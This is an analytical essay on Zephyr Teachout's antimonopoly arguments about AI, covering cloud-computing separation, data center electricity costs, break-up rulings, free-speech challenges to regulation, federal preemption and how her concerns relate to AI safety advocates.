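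She also writes that "a functioning democracy cannot depend on Microsoft's goodwill". As an example, the Open Markets Institute says that Microsoft cancelled the email access of Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, in May 2025, after the Trump administration sanctioned the court. If so, the problem was less Microsoft's goodwill than its exposure to American law, and an independent American cloud company would be bound by the same sanctions.

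### The "AI tax" on electricity

In *Americans Are Being Bled Dry by Hidden Taxes* (April 2026), Teachout argues that households pay three private taxes on their electricity bills. The "AI tax" is the cost of supplying data centers, the "utility tax" is what private utilities overcharge, and the "war tax" is the rise in gas prices that followed the US attack on Iran.

Teachout gives two figures for the AI tax, and neither is much use without its source. She writes that wholesale power prices are up well over 250 percent in parts of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest where companies are building data centers. She gives no starting date, which matters because wholesale prices swing so much. Household bills rise by a much smaller percentage than wholesale prices because they also cover power lines and other costs.

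She then cites a Goldman Sachs prediction that data centers' added demand will account for 40 percent of future electricity costs. This could mean 40 percent of the whole bill or 40 percent of the increase. If a $100 bill rises to $120, data centers would account for $48 under the first reading and $8 under the second. The second seems more plausible as a measure of added cost, since the bill rose by only $20.

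Data centers can raise electricity prices without any monopoly in AI. A hundred small companies doing the same amount of computing would need roughly as much power as three large ones. Household bills depend heavily on how regulators divide the cost of new plants and lines. The monopolies involved are mainly the utilities, which have exclusive territories, and Teachout's remedies in this column target energy companies. She wants states to stop utility mergers and invest in local solar, wind and storage.

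### What the remedies would do for a startup

In the 2025 column, Teachout endorses equal access to the cloud, public oversight and rate regulation as an immediate step, followed by divestiture. In 2020, she and Rahman made a similar case for treating social platforms as utilities. Her colleagues at the institute sound more cautious about timing. In *Cloud computing is too important to be left to the Big Three*, Von Thun calls separation the most ambitious step and asks governments to consider it. In *Taming the Hyperscalers*, Von Thun and Colville would also accept functional separation, in which the parent company keeps the cloud business but must run it separately from its other businesses. The institute also wants governments to move some of their own contracts to smaller providers and fund public computing for researchers and startups.

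Teachout's column is too short to explain how any of this would work in law. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) give a detailed version in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, which her column doesn't mention. They divide the industry into chips, cloud computing, models and applications, and argue that this structure is stable enough to regulate even though the technology changes quickly. They prefer rules set in advance to antitrust suits, which come after the harm.

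Suppose a startup sells an AI model to law firms and rents its computing from a cloud owner that sells a rival model. Providing the computing costs the owner $6 million a month. The startup pays $10 million for it and charges its customers $12 million, which leaves $2 million before its other costs. If the owner then offers the law firms the same service for $9 million, the startup would lose $1 million a month by matching that price, while the owner would still make $3 million.

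The owner would have made $4 million by renting to the startup, so undercutting it costs the owner money at first. That makes sense only if the owner expects to gain later, for example by raising prices once the startup has gone. The owner can also give its own model priority access to scarce chips, watch how the startup's usage grows, or include its own model in office software that the law firms already buy.

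*Equal access* would forbid the owner to put its own AI division ahead of the startup for chips or charge the startup more than that division. It wouldn't stop the $9 million offer, because the $10 million that the AI division would also "pay" for computing would go to its own parent. Narechania and Sitaraman consider such rules second best because regulators have to catch each violation, often relying on complaints from businesses that are afraid to anger their supplier. *Public oversight*, such as regular audits, would make violations easier to catch but wouldn't remove the reason for them.

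*Rate regulation* does help with the price. If a regulator capped the price of the computing at $7 million, the startup could match the $9 million offer and keep $2 million. But the regulator would have to work out what the computing costs to provide. Nie and Tasin (2025), in *What the EU Needs to Do to Challenge Big Tech Cloud Dominance*, cite an expert's warning that separating accounts is hard when public and commercial services share costs. A data center that also runs the owner's search engine or store would raise the same problem. Nie and Tasin would try Europe's existing competition rules for digital platforms before treating the cloud as a utility.

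*Divestiture* goes furthest. An independent cloud company has no model of its own to favor, and the rival AI business would actually have to pay the $10 million, so it would lose money at $9 million. Divestiture is also easier to enforce, since a regulator only has to check whether a company is in a forbidden line of business. But the independent cloud could still charge everyone $10 million or give its largest customer a private discount, so Narechania and Sitaraman would combine separation with equal access. Even without its cloud, Microsoft could still put its own model into Office, which none of the four remedies clearly addresses.

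Even after selling its own AI business, a cloud company that holds a stake in another AI company has a reason to favor that company over its competitors. Narechania and Sitaraman's historical model for separation is the Hepburn Act of 1906, which, with one exception, barred railroads from carrying commodities produced by companies in which they held a stake. A rule that broad would make cloud owners choose between investing in AI companies and hosting them. Teachout doesn't say whether she would support such a rule, but her argument about conflicts of interest seems to require one.

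### Competition among models

The best case against treating AI as a monopoly concerns models and comes from *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), by Goldstein and Salib, a philosopher and a law professor. They respond directly to Narechania and Sitaraman, who worry that because a model costs a lot to train and little to run, one company could serve everyone at the lowest cost. Its users would also supply data that improved the model and attracted more users.

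Goldstein and Salib reply that only the best model is expensive. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a better one for just over $5 million, not counting the research behind it. Each further improvement takes disproportionately more computing, so a company willing to be slightly behind can save most of the cost. User data has also become less important. Companies now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems with checkable answers and the training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. Prices have fallen, as this theory predicts. OpenAI charged $10 for o3 to read a million tokens (words or pieces of words) and $1.25 for GPT-5, its more capable successor.

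The industry's record so far fits their argument. Developers of models that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek and Meta, consistently match what the best models could do about six months earlier, according to Goldstein and Salib. The leading developer has also changed. In 2017 Google looked like the obvious future monopolist because it had plenty of money, its own data centers and the new transformer, the design behind today's language models. But OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it, and within two or three years those two, Google and xAI had each had a plausible claim to the best model. That would be surprising if owning a cloud made it easy to shut out rivals.

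But Goldstein and Salib limit their argument to models. They agree that the markets for chips and cloud computing look considerably more concentrated, but they take no position on how those markets will develop. They also set aside companies that operate at several levels, which are the ones Teachout is worried about. Even a model that is free to download has to run on somebody's chips. Narechania and Sitaraman also describe how Amazon built a database service on the open-source program MongoDB in 2019 and so competed with its developers.

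The leading AI companies also have close financial ties to the cloud owners. According to the AI Now Institute, as of mid-2025 Microsoft was entitled to 20 percent of OpenAI's revenue, and OpenAI sold developers access to its models only through Microsoft's cloud. Amazon and Google had both invested in Anthropic. In February 2026, Amazon joined a $110 billion funding round for OpenAI, which Goldstein and Salib cite as a sign that new entrants can raise money. They add that none of these investors controls the companies outright, and that Microsoft and OpenAI quarrel as often as they cooperate. The AI companies do compete on models, but a cloud owner with stakes in several of them can profit whichever one wins. AI Now argues that cheaper models may even help cloud owners, because people will use them more and buy more computing.

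Goldstein and Salib think utility rules would be a "disaster" for models, because a regulator would have to pick an approach and nobody can forecast which one will work. This is a serious objection to Narechania and Sitaraman, who would extend equal-access rules to models. It is weaker against Teachout's column, which proposes utility rules for the cloud.

They also sketch a future in which competition works well. By 2045, four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year, about 1.5 percent of a $672 trillion world economy, and keep only 1 percent of that revenue as profit. They call such companies "immensely powerful" despite their lack of monopoly power. Teachout suggested in 2018 that a company with around 2 percent of *national* output might become too important for legislators to let fail. Revenue isn't the same as output, so the comparison is loose, but she would surely object to these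 companies however little they charged.

### What courts have done with break-up requests

American judges refused two major break-up requests in late 2025. A federal court had found in 2024 that Google illegally monopolized internet search and search advertising, and the Justice Department asked Judge Amit Mehta to make it sell its Chrome browser. He declined in September 2025, reasoning that Google had not used its ownership of Chrome to impose the illegal restraints. He banned exclusive contracts for distributing Google's search and AI products and ordered the company to share some search data with qualified competitors, but he let it keep paying to be the default search engine.

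Generative AI influenced the ruling in two ways. Mehta thought that AI companies were better placed to challenge Google than any search rival had been for years, which made him reluctant to intervene heavily in the market. But he also applied the ban on exclusive contracts to Google's Gemini app, so that Google couldn't use such contracts to dominate chatbots as it had dominated search. The ban doesn't address the AI Now Institute's earlier complaint that Google was building Gemini into its search engine, where millions of people would use it without having chosen it.

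In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled against the Federal Trade Commission, which had sued in 2020 to make Meta give up Instagram and WhatsApp. The commission had to prove that Meta was a monopolist at the time of the ruling, and Boasberg found that Meta now competed with TikTok and YouTube. The industry can change a lot in five years, which is one reason Narechania and Sitaraman prefer rules set in advance. It's also a reason to doubt that regulators could have written the right rules in 2020.

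Both cases depended on what a specific company had done and how much power it had in a specific market. Teachout's argument for separating the cloud does not depend on such findings, because she objects to the conflict of interest itself. Under current antitrust law, a judge could not order Amazon to sell its cloud business solely because of a conflict of interest, so a legislature would have to pass the general rule she wants.

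## Who should govern AI: companies, Washington or the states (2023 to 2026)

A legislature that passes the kind of general rule Teachout wants still has to defend it in court, where technology companies often argue that regulation violates their freedom of speech. She opposed that argument in *NetChoice v. Paxton*, a case about a 2021 Texas law that barred the largest social media platforms from removing or demoting posts because of the views in them. NetChoice, a trade group that represents companies including Google and Facebook, sued to block the law. Before the Supreme Court heard the case in February 2024, Teachout and four other scholars, including Lawrence Lessig and Tim Wu, joined the American Economic Liberties Project in a brief supporting Texas.

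### Free speech as a defense against regulation

*Review of Amicus Briefs Filed in NetChoice Cases Before the Supreme Court* (Miller, Lennett and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the brief's argument. The brief relied on *PruneYard* (1980), in which the Court let California require a shopping center to admit people collecting signatures. It argued that a state could similarly bar a platform that is open to everyone from discriminating among its users, and that newspapers are different because their editors control what goes into them. The brief warned that treating platforms like newspapers would make them immune from nearly any regulation in the public interest.

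Teachout said in the announcement of the brief, *Economic Liberties and Legal and Historical Scholars File Amicus Brief*, that wider speech protection would "stymie" AI regulation, antitrust and rules for children's social media. AI systems mostly produce or select words, sounds and images. If every such selection counts as protected speech, judges must view any law about a chatbot's design with a suspicion that few laws survive.

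PEN America, which defends free expression, opposed the Texas law, arguing that a state can no more force a website to carry posts than force a bookstore to stock a controversial book. It saw the Texas law and a similar one in Florida as attempts by politicians to correct a supposed bias against their side. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law also wanted both laws struck down, arguing that they would make it harder for platforms to remove abuse of Black users. But it asked for a narrow ruling that left room for future laws against online discrimination. Such a ruling would have avoided the general immunity that worried Teachout.

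In July 2024 the Court sent both cases back to the lower courts without upholding or striking down either law. Teachout (2024), in *The Roberts Supreme Court’s Decision on Netchoice Was Righteous*, called this a win because a broad victory for NetChoice would have halted future regulation. She was most encouraged by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who asked whether a platform makes an expressive choice when it tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and the tool decides what that means. Eugene Volokh noted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Four Justices in Netchoice Flag Question Whether First Amendment Protects AI-Curated Materials* that three other justices raised similar doubts. Volokh himself has argued that the First Amendment generally protects AI output.

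Teachout's reading of the ruling is somewhat generous. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion compared curated feeds to newspapers, a comparison the brief had resisted. Teachout dismisses those passages as non-binding, but lower courts tend to follow such guidance. Before the ruling, she had said that the Texas law's general provisions fit long-standing principles, but afterwards she called both laws "badly crafted".

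A later case helps her more. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok or lose access to American platforms. Teachout (2025), in *On TikTok, the Supreme Court Did the Right Thing*, saw good news for AI regulation, because the justices accepted that rules about who controls a company don't directly regulate expression. That reasoning could protect a law separating cloud companies from AI businesses. An American company would argue that the TikTok law was about a foreign adversary.

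NetChoice has since used the argument Teachout feared. Its *Gov. Hochul Should VETO the RAISE Act* objected that New York's AI safety law, which requires the largest AI developers to write safety protocols for severe risks, "compels speech". The constitutional question was still open in September 2026, when Megan Iorio of EPIC told a panel of the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) that some of what developers do is expressive and some isn't.

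### Owners who depend on government favor

Teachout (2025), *So Long as Oligarchs Control the Public Square, There Will Be Corruption*, takes up PEN America's worry about politicians who control what people can read. After the late-night host Jimmy Kimmel criticized Donald Trump and his followers, Brendan Carr, the chair of the Federal Communications Commission, hinted at punishing the companies that broadcast Kimmel. ABC suspended Kimmel and reversed itself only after a public outcry. Many people saw the reversal as a victory for protest. Teachout was more interested in why the threat had worked at all, which she attributed to a few companies owning most of the media.

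She adds that the large technology companies praise Trump while he grants them tariff exceptions and promotes their interests in talks with the European Union. This fits her broad definition of corruption, which covers using public power for private ends even when no one pays a bribe. In her 2018 essay the company used public power this way, but here the president also gains, because owners who need favors keep quiet. She blames the structure of the market and explicitly not "character flaws in Mark Zuckerberg", so she wants protections that would work whoever was in charge. She proposes that Congress repeal the Telecommunications Act of 1996 and that state attorneys general block media mergers in the meantime.

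Small owners need broadcast licenses too, and they can less easily afford a legal fight. With a hundred owners, though, an official has to make a hundred threats, and any recipient may go public. But break-ups also give officials something to threaten companies with. A president who controls merger reviews and antitrust suits can spare his friends, which is a good reason for Teachout to prefer fixed rules to case-by-case enforcement.

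AI companies have reacted to pressure in different ways. Teachout accuses Google of abandoning its early opposition to Trump and suppressing content critical of the immigration agency ICE. Anthropic sued the Pentagon in 2026 for designating the company a supply-chain risk. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* covers the case.

### AI money in elections

Teachout has written very little about the AI industry's political spending. In her TikTok column, she supports banning companies with some foreign ownership from giving to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, but she doesn't discuss the super PACs that AI companies and their investors have set up.

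AI companies fought one of their biggest political battles in Zephyr Teachout's own city. Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Groups favoring safety rules, including one backed by Anthropic, spent $19 million supporting him, according to Fortune (2026). Leading the Future, which has ties to OpenAI's president and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, spent $8 million opposing him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who promised not to take cues from either company.

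AI is a concentrated industry, yet its leading companies paid to fight each other, which counts against the claim in Teachout's 2018 essay that a few large firms can easily agree on what to ask of government. These companies may still cooperate where their interests coincide, such as on subsidies or access to electricity. One defeat also doesn't show that the money is harmless. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that Leading the Future had raised over $100 million and entered nearly 30 races. A legislator elsewhere may avoid the subject of AI to keep such a group out of her district.

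### Companies that promise to restrain themselves

Teachout objects to self-governance even when executives are honest. She argued in 2018 that public-spirited executives would still be unelected rulers, and she added in her October 2025 column that a country can't rely on "hope, shame, or anger" to stop abuses. A company that keeps its promises this year could abandon them later if its executives change their minds or it gets new management or investors.

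OpenAI is a good test because its founders tried to build restraint into the company's structure. A nonprofit controlled the business, investors' profits were capped, and the charter committed OpenAI to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that was close to building human-level AI. In April 2025, *Not for Private Gain* (Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues, 2025) asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop a plan to remove the nonprofit's control. The signers, who included former employees, Lessig and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton but not Teachout, complained that OpenAI had also broken a promise to give its safety team 20 percent of its computing power. That October the two officials let a revised plan proceed with the nonprofit still formally in charge, and the parts of the original structure that lasted were the ones a public official could enforce.

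In September 2026 the leaders of three major AI companies seemed to agree that it was time to slow down. In *Holding up more voices in this big week*, the legal scholar Palfrey (2026) welcomed this but called it "just words from corporate actors" with a long record of charging ahead, and thought it was unclear whether anything would change.

A company that slowed down on its own would be at a disadvantage to rivals that kept training, and it could resume whenever it liked.

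A joint commitment would address the first problem. According to the California State Senate, the legislators behind the AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois have asked the leading developers for an agreement that outsiders would verify, and stressed that it wouldn't replace legislation. But competitors who jointly decide to hold back their products invite antitrust scrutiny. A legislature can impose the same delay on every developer without asking them to coordinate.

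### One national standard or many laws

Under the Constitution, Congress can displace state law, a power called preemption. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to bar states for ten years from enforcing laws aimed at AI models, AI systems or automated decisions (R Street Institute, *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*). A ban that broad would probably have covered most state laws on algorithmic prices and pay. The Senate removed it on July 1, 2025, which Hung's *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (2026) calls a clear rejection. That December, Trump issued an executive order directing the attorney general to sue states over their AI laws, and in March 2026 he proposed a national framework that included preemption.

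Teachout replied on X: "We do not need a national framework for AI. Of any kind." But in the statement, quoted in *The Nation Is Siding With Humanity* (vanden Heuvel and Nichols, 2026), she went on to ask for both state and federal laws. The two demands are consistent if "framework" means a single law that replaces all others. If Congress gave developers 15 days to report serious incidents, for example, such a law would override New York's three-day deadline, whereas a federal minimum standard would leave it in place. Teachout wants Congress to add protections and leave the states' own in place, including "common law, liability, antitrust, and more". The 2025 moratorium was even further from her position because, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out, it would have removed state rules without supplying a federal one.

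A single national standard has a democratic case as well as a commercial one. Developers train a model once and sell it everywhere, so a strict rule in California can bind people in Ohio who have no vote there. Frazier (2025) submitted his testimony, *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier*, to a House hearing whose title presented a choice between a nationwide strategy and "Californication". The law professor Alan Morrison had made a similar point in the NetChoice cases, arguing that only Congress should decide what websites must carry, since Florida's choice would affect everyone. Opponents of monopoly should also take compliance costs seriously, because Google can afford the lawyers to deal with fifty sets of rules more easily than a startup can.

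State safety laws have not produced fifty sets of rules so far. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed replacing the text of the RAISE Act almost word for word with California's law, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Phillips-Robins and Singer describe the overlap between the final versions as overwhelming in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (2026). These laws also apply to the largest developers, so they mostly don't affect startups. The Carnegie Endowment would let Congress begin with national security and thinks universal preemption is unnecessary for now.

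The argument for a single national rule is also much stronger for some laws than for others. A rule about training a model affects everyone who uses it, but Colorado can regulate its drivers' pay without changing anyone's pay in Ohio. Teachout has worked mainly on pay and prices, where the case for letting states set their own rules is strongest.

But companies can influence states too. Hochul's rewrite came amid intense lobbying, and Teachout herself writes in her history of the movement that the railroad owner Jay Gould kept a room in Albany for handing out cash to legislators. The advantage of state power is that a company has to win in many capitals instead of winning once in Washington through a preemption law.

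### Breaking up power or supervising it

That history appears in Teachout (2026), *We Were Founded on Anti-Monopoly Principles*, a June feature that describes a split among early twentieth-century reformers. Louis Brandeis, later a Supreme Court justice, and W.E.B. Du Bois wanted to take apart the big banks and stop the same people from sitting on the boards of several companies. Herbert Croly, whose book *The Promise of American Life* influenced Theodore Roosevelt, thought giant corporations were inevitable and wanted expert administrators to steer them. Teachout sides with Brandeis. She thinks Croly's acceptance of giant corporations eventually combined with Milton Friedman's enthusiasm for deregulation, which left those corporations in place without supervision.

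Teachout's support for utility regulation looks like Croly's approach, since it leaves a company whole under public control. But she counts the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, which didn't break up any companies, as the first federal anti-monopoly law. It made railroads publish their prices and charge equal rates. Checking whether two customers paid the same is fairly simple, but deciding what they should have paid requires estimating costs and a reasonable profit, which is the expert management she criticizes.

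Equal access therefore fits her side of the split, but rate regulation does so poorly. Teachout's own April 2026 column on electricity offers evidence against rate regulation. She writes that private utilities lobby for unreasonable increases and have overcharged Americans by $5 billion a year over three decades. A regulator setting prices for Amazon's cloud would face a richer company and a faster-changing technology. This may be why her plan for the cloud treats utility rules as a first step and divestiture as the goal, but she hasn't explained how to keep those rules from becoming permanent.

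### Local resistance to data centers

Teachout thinks the movement is most alive in local campaigns against data centers, whose members she calls heirs of the Boston Tea Party. In her telling, the colonists who dumped the tea were resisting a bailout of the East India Company, a monopoly that was too big to fail. Her October 2025 column had already recommended opposing data centers as something people could do immediately. Her next book, *Anti-Monopoly: A Citizen's Guide*, is due on January 5, 2027, and the publisher presents it as an answer to writers who would sacrifice local democracy to efficiency. (The Nation's author note misspells the title as "Anti-Monophy".)

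Phenomenal World (2026) reports that 65 percent of Americans oppose new data centers in their community, and that average electricity bills in Pennsylvania, where construction has accelerated, rose 13 percent in a year. Many opponents cite energy costs, which don't depend on who owns the data center, so it's unclear how many of them object to monopoly in particular.

Blocking data center construction could help the companies Teachout wants to weaken. If nobody can build, existing data centers become more valuable, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google already dominate the business of renting them out. A town that bargains over who pays for power lines avoids this problem better than one that refuses construction. Teachout doesn't discuss this trade-off in these columns.

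### Teachout and AI safety

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national ban on new data centers until Congress passed laws to make AI safe, share its profits and prevent it from raising electricity prices. The bill brought together people with different fears. Those who worry chiefly about AI safety fear that developers will build systems more capable than humans and lose control of them. Brookings notes that Stephen Hawking and leading AI researchers raised this concern in 2014, and that hundreds of prominent people signed a statement in 2023 ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. They see the cause as technical as well as economic, because nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably safe. The Future of Life Institute wants a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus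 that it is safe and strong public support for it.

Teachout fears private rule by the companies, which she blames on concentrated ownership, and she wants to divide that ownership. If one company owned a perfectly obedient AI and used it to run half the economy, she would consider that a disaster, but someone worried only about loss of control would not. If fifty equal companies were all building systems they couldn't control, her remedies would have succeeded in dividing ownership, but the danger of extinction would remain. Malo Bourgon, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Clearer Thinking that concentration of power is a separate concern from the existential risks he spends much of his time on.

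Teachout herself has said little about the second danger, catastrophic risk. The Nation's list of her columns from January 2025 to June 2026 has no title about extinction or the RAISE Act. The "societal mayhem" in her cloud column would result from a company's collapse. Her statement on preemption mentions children, workers, consumers and journalism before ending with "everything", which could include catastrophic risk, though she doesn't say so.

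The two camps still want many of the same laws. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose signers include the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, calls for prohibiting superintelligence until it is safe. It also opposes AI monopolies, bailouts and industry self-regulation, and would make developers legally liable for harm. Bores argued in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom* that states must act until Congress sets standards. His position is close to Teachout's, though Bores seems more willing to let federal standards take over.

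The alliance is uneasy. Transformer's Shakeel Hashim thinks safety is a "very junior partner" to labor and environmental concerns in the populist movement against AI. He notes that Sanders spoke at length about existential risk when announcing the bill, while Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" for harms such as deepfakes and electricity costs.

The deeper conflict is over competition. Sebastian Mallaby told Mounk that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each began with the idea of being safer than what came before, and each became another competitor. If each developer independently has a 90 percent chance of waiting for safety tests before releasing a powerful model, the chance that all of them wait is 81 percent with two developers and about 35 percent with ten. Competition may also make each developer less willing to wait, and with more developers, a regulator has more laboratories to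 inspect.

A market with few companies is not automatically safer, however. A dominant developer can be reckless without a rival to expose it, and it has more power to resist inspectors. Teachout's remedies would also differ in how they affect the race. Separating Google's cloud from its AI business wouldn't create another developer and might leave the existing one with less money. Guaranteeing startups equal access to computing probably would create more developers. If the law made every developer pass the same tests before release, the number of companies would matter less, but someone would have to judge whether a model had passed, which is a job for the kind of expert administrator Croly had in mind.
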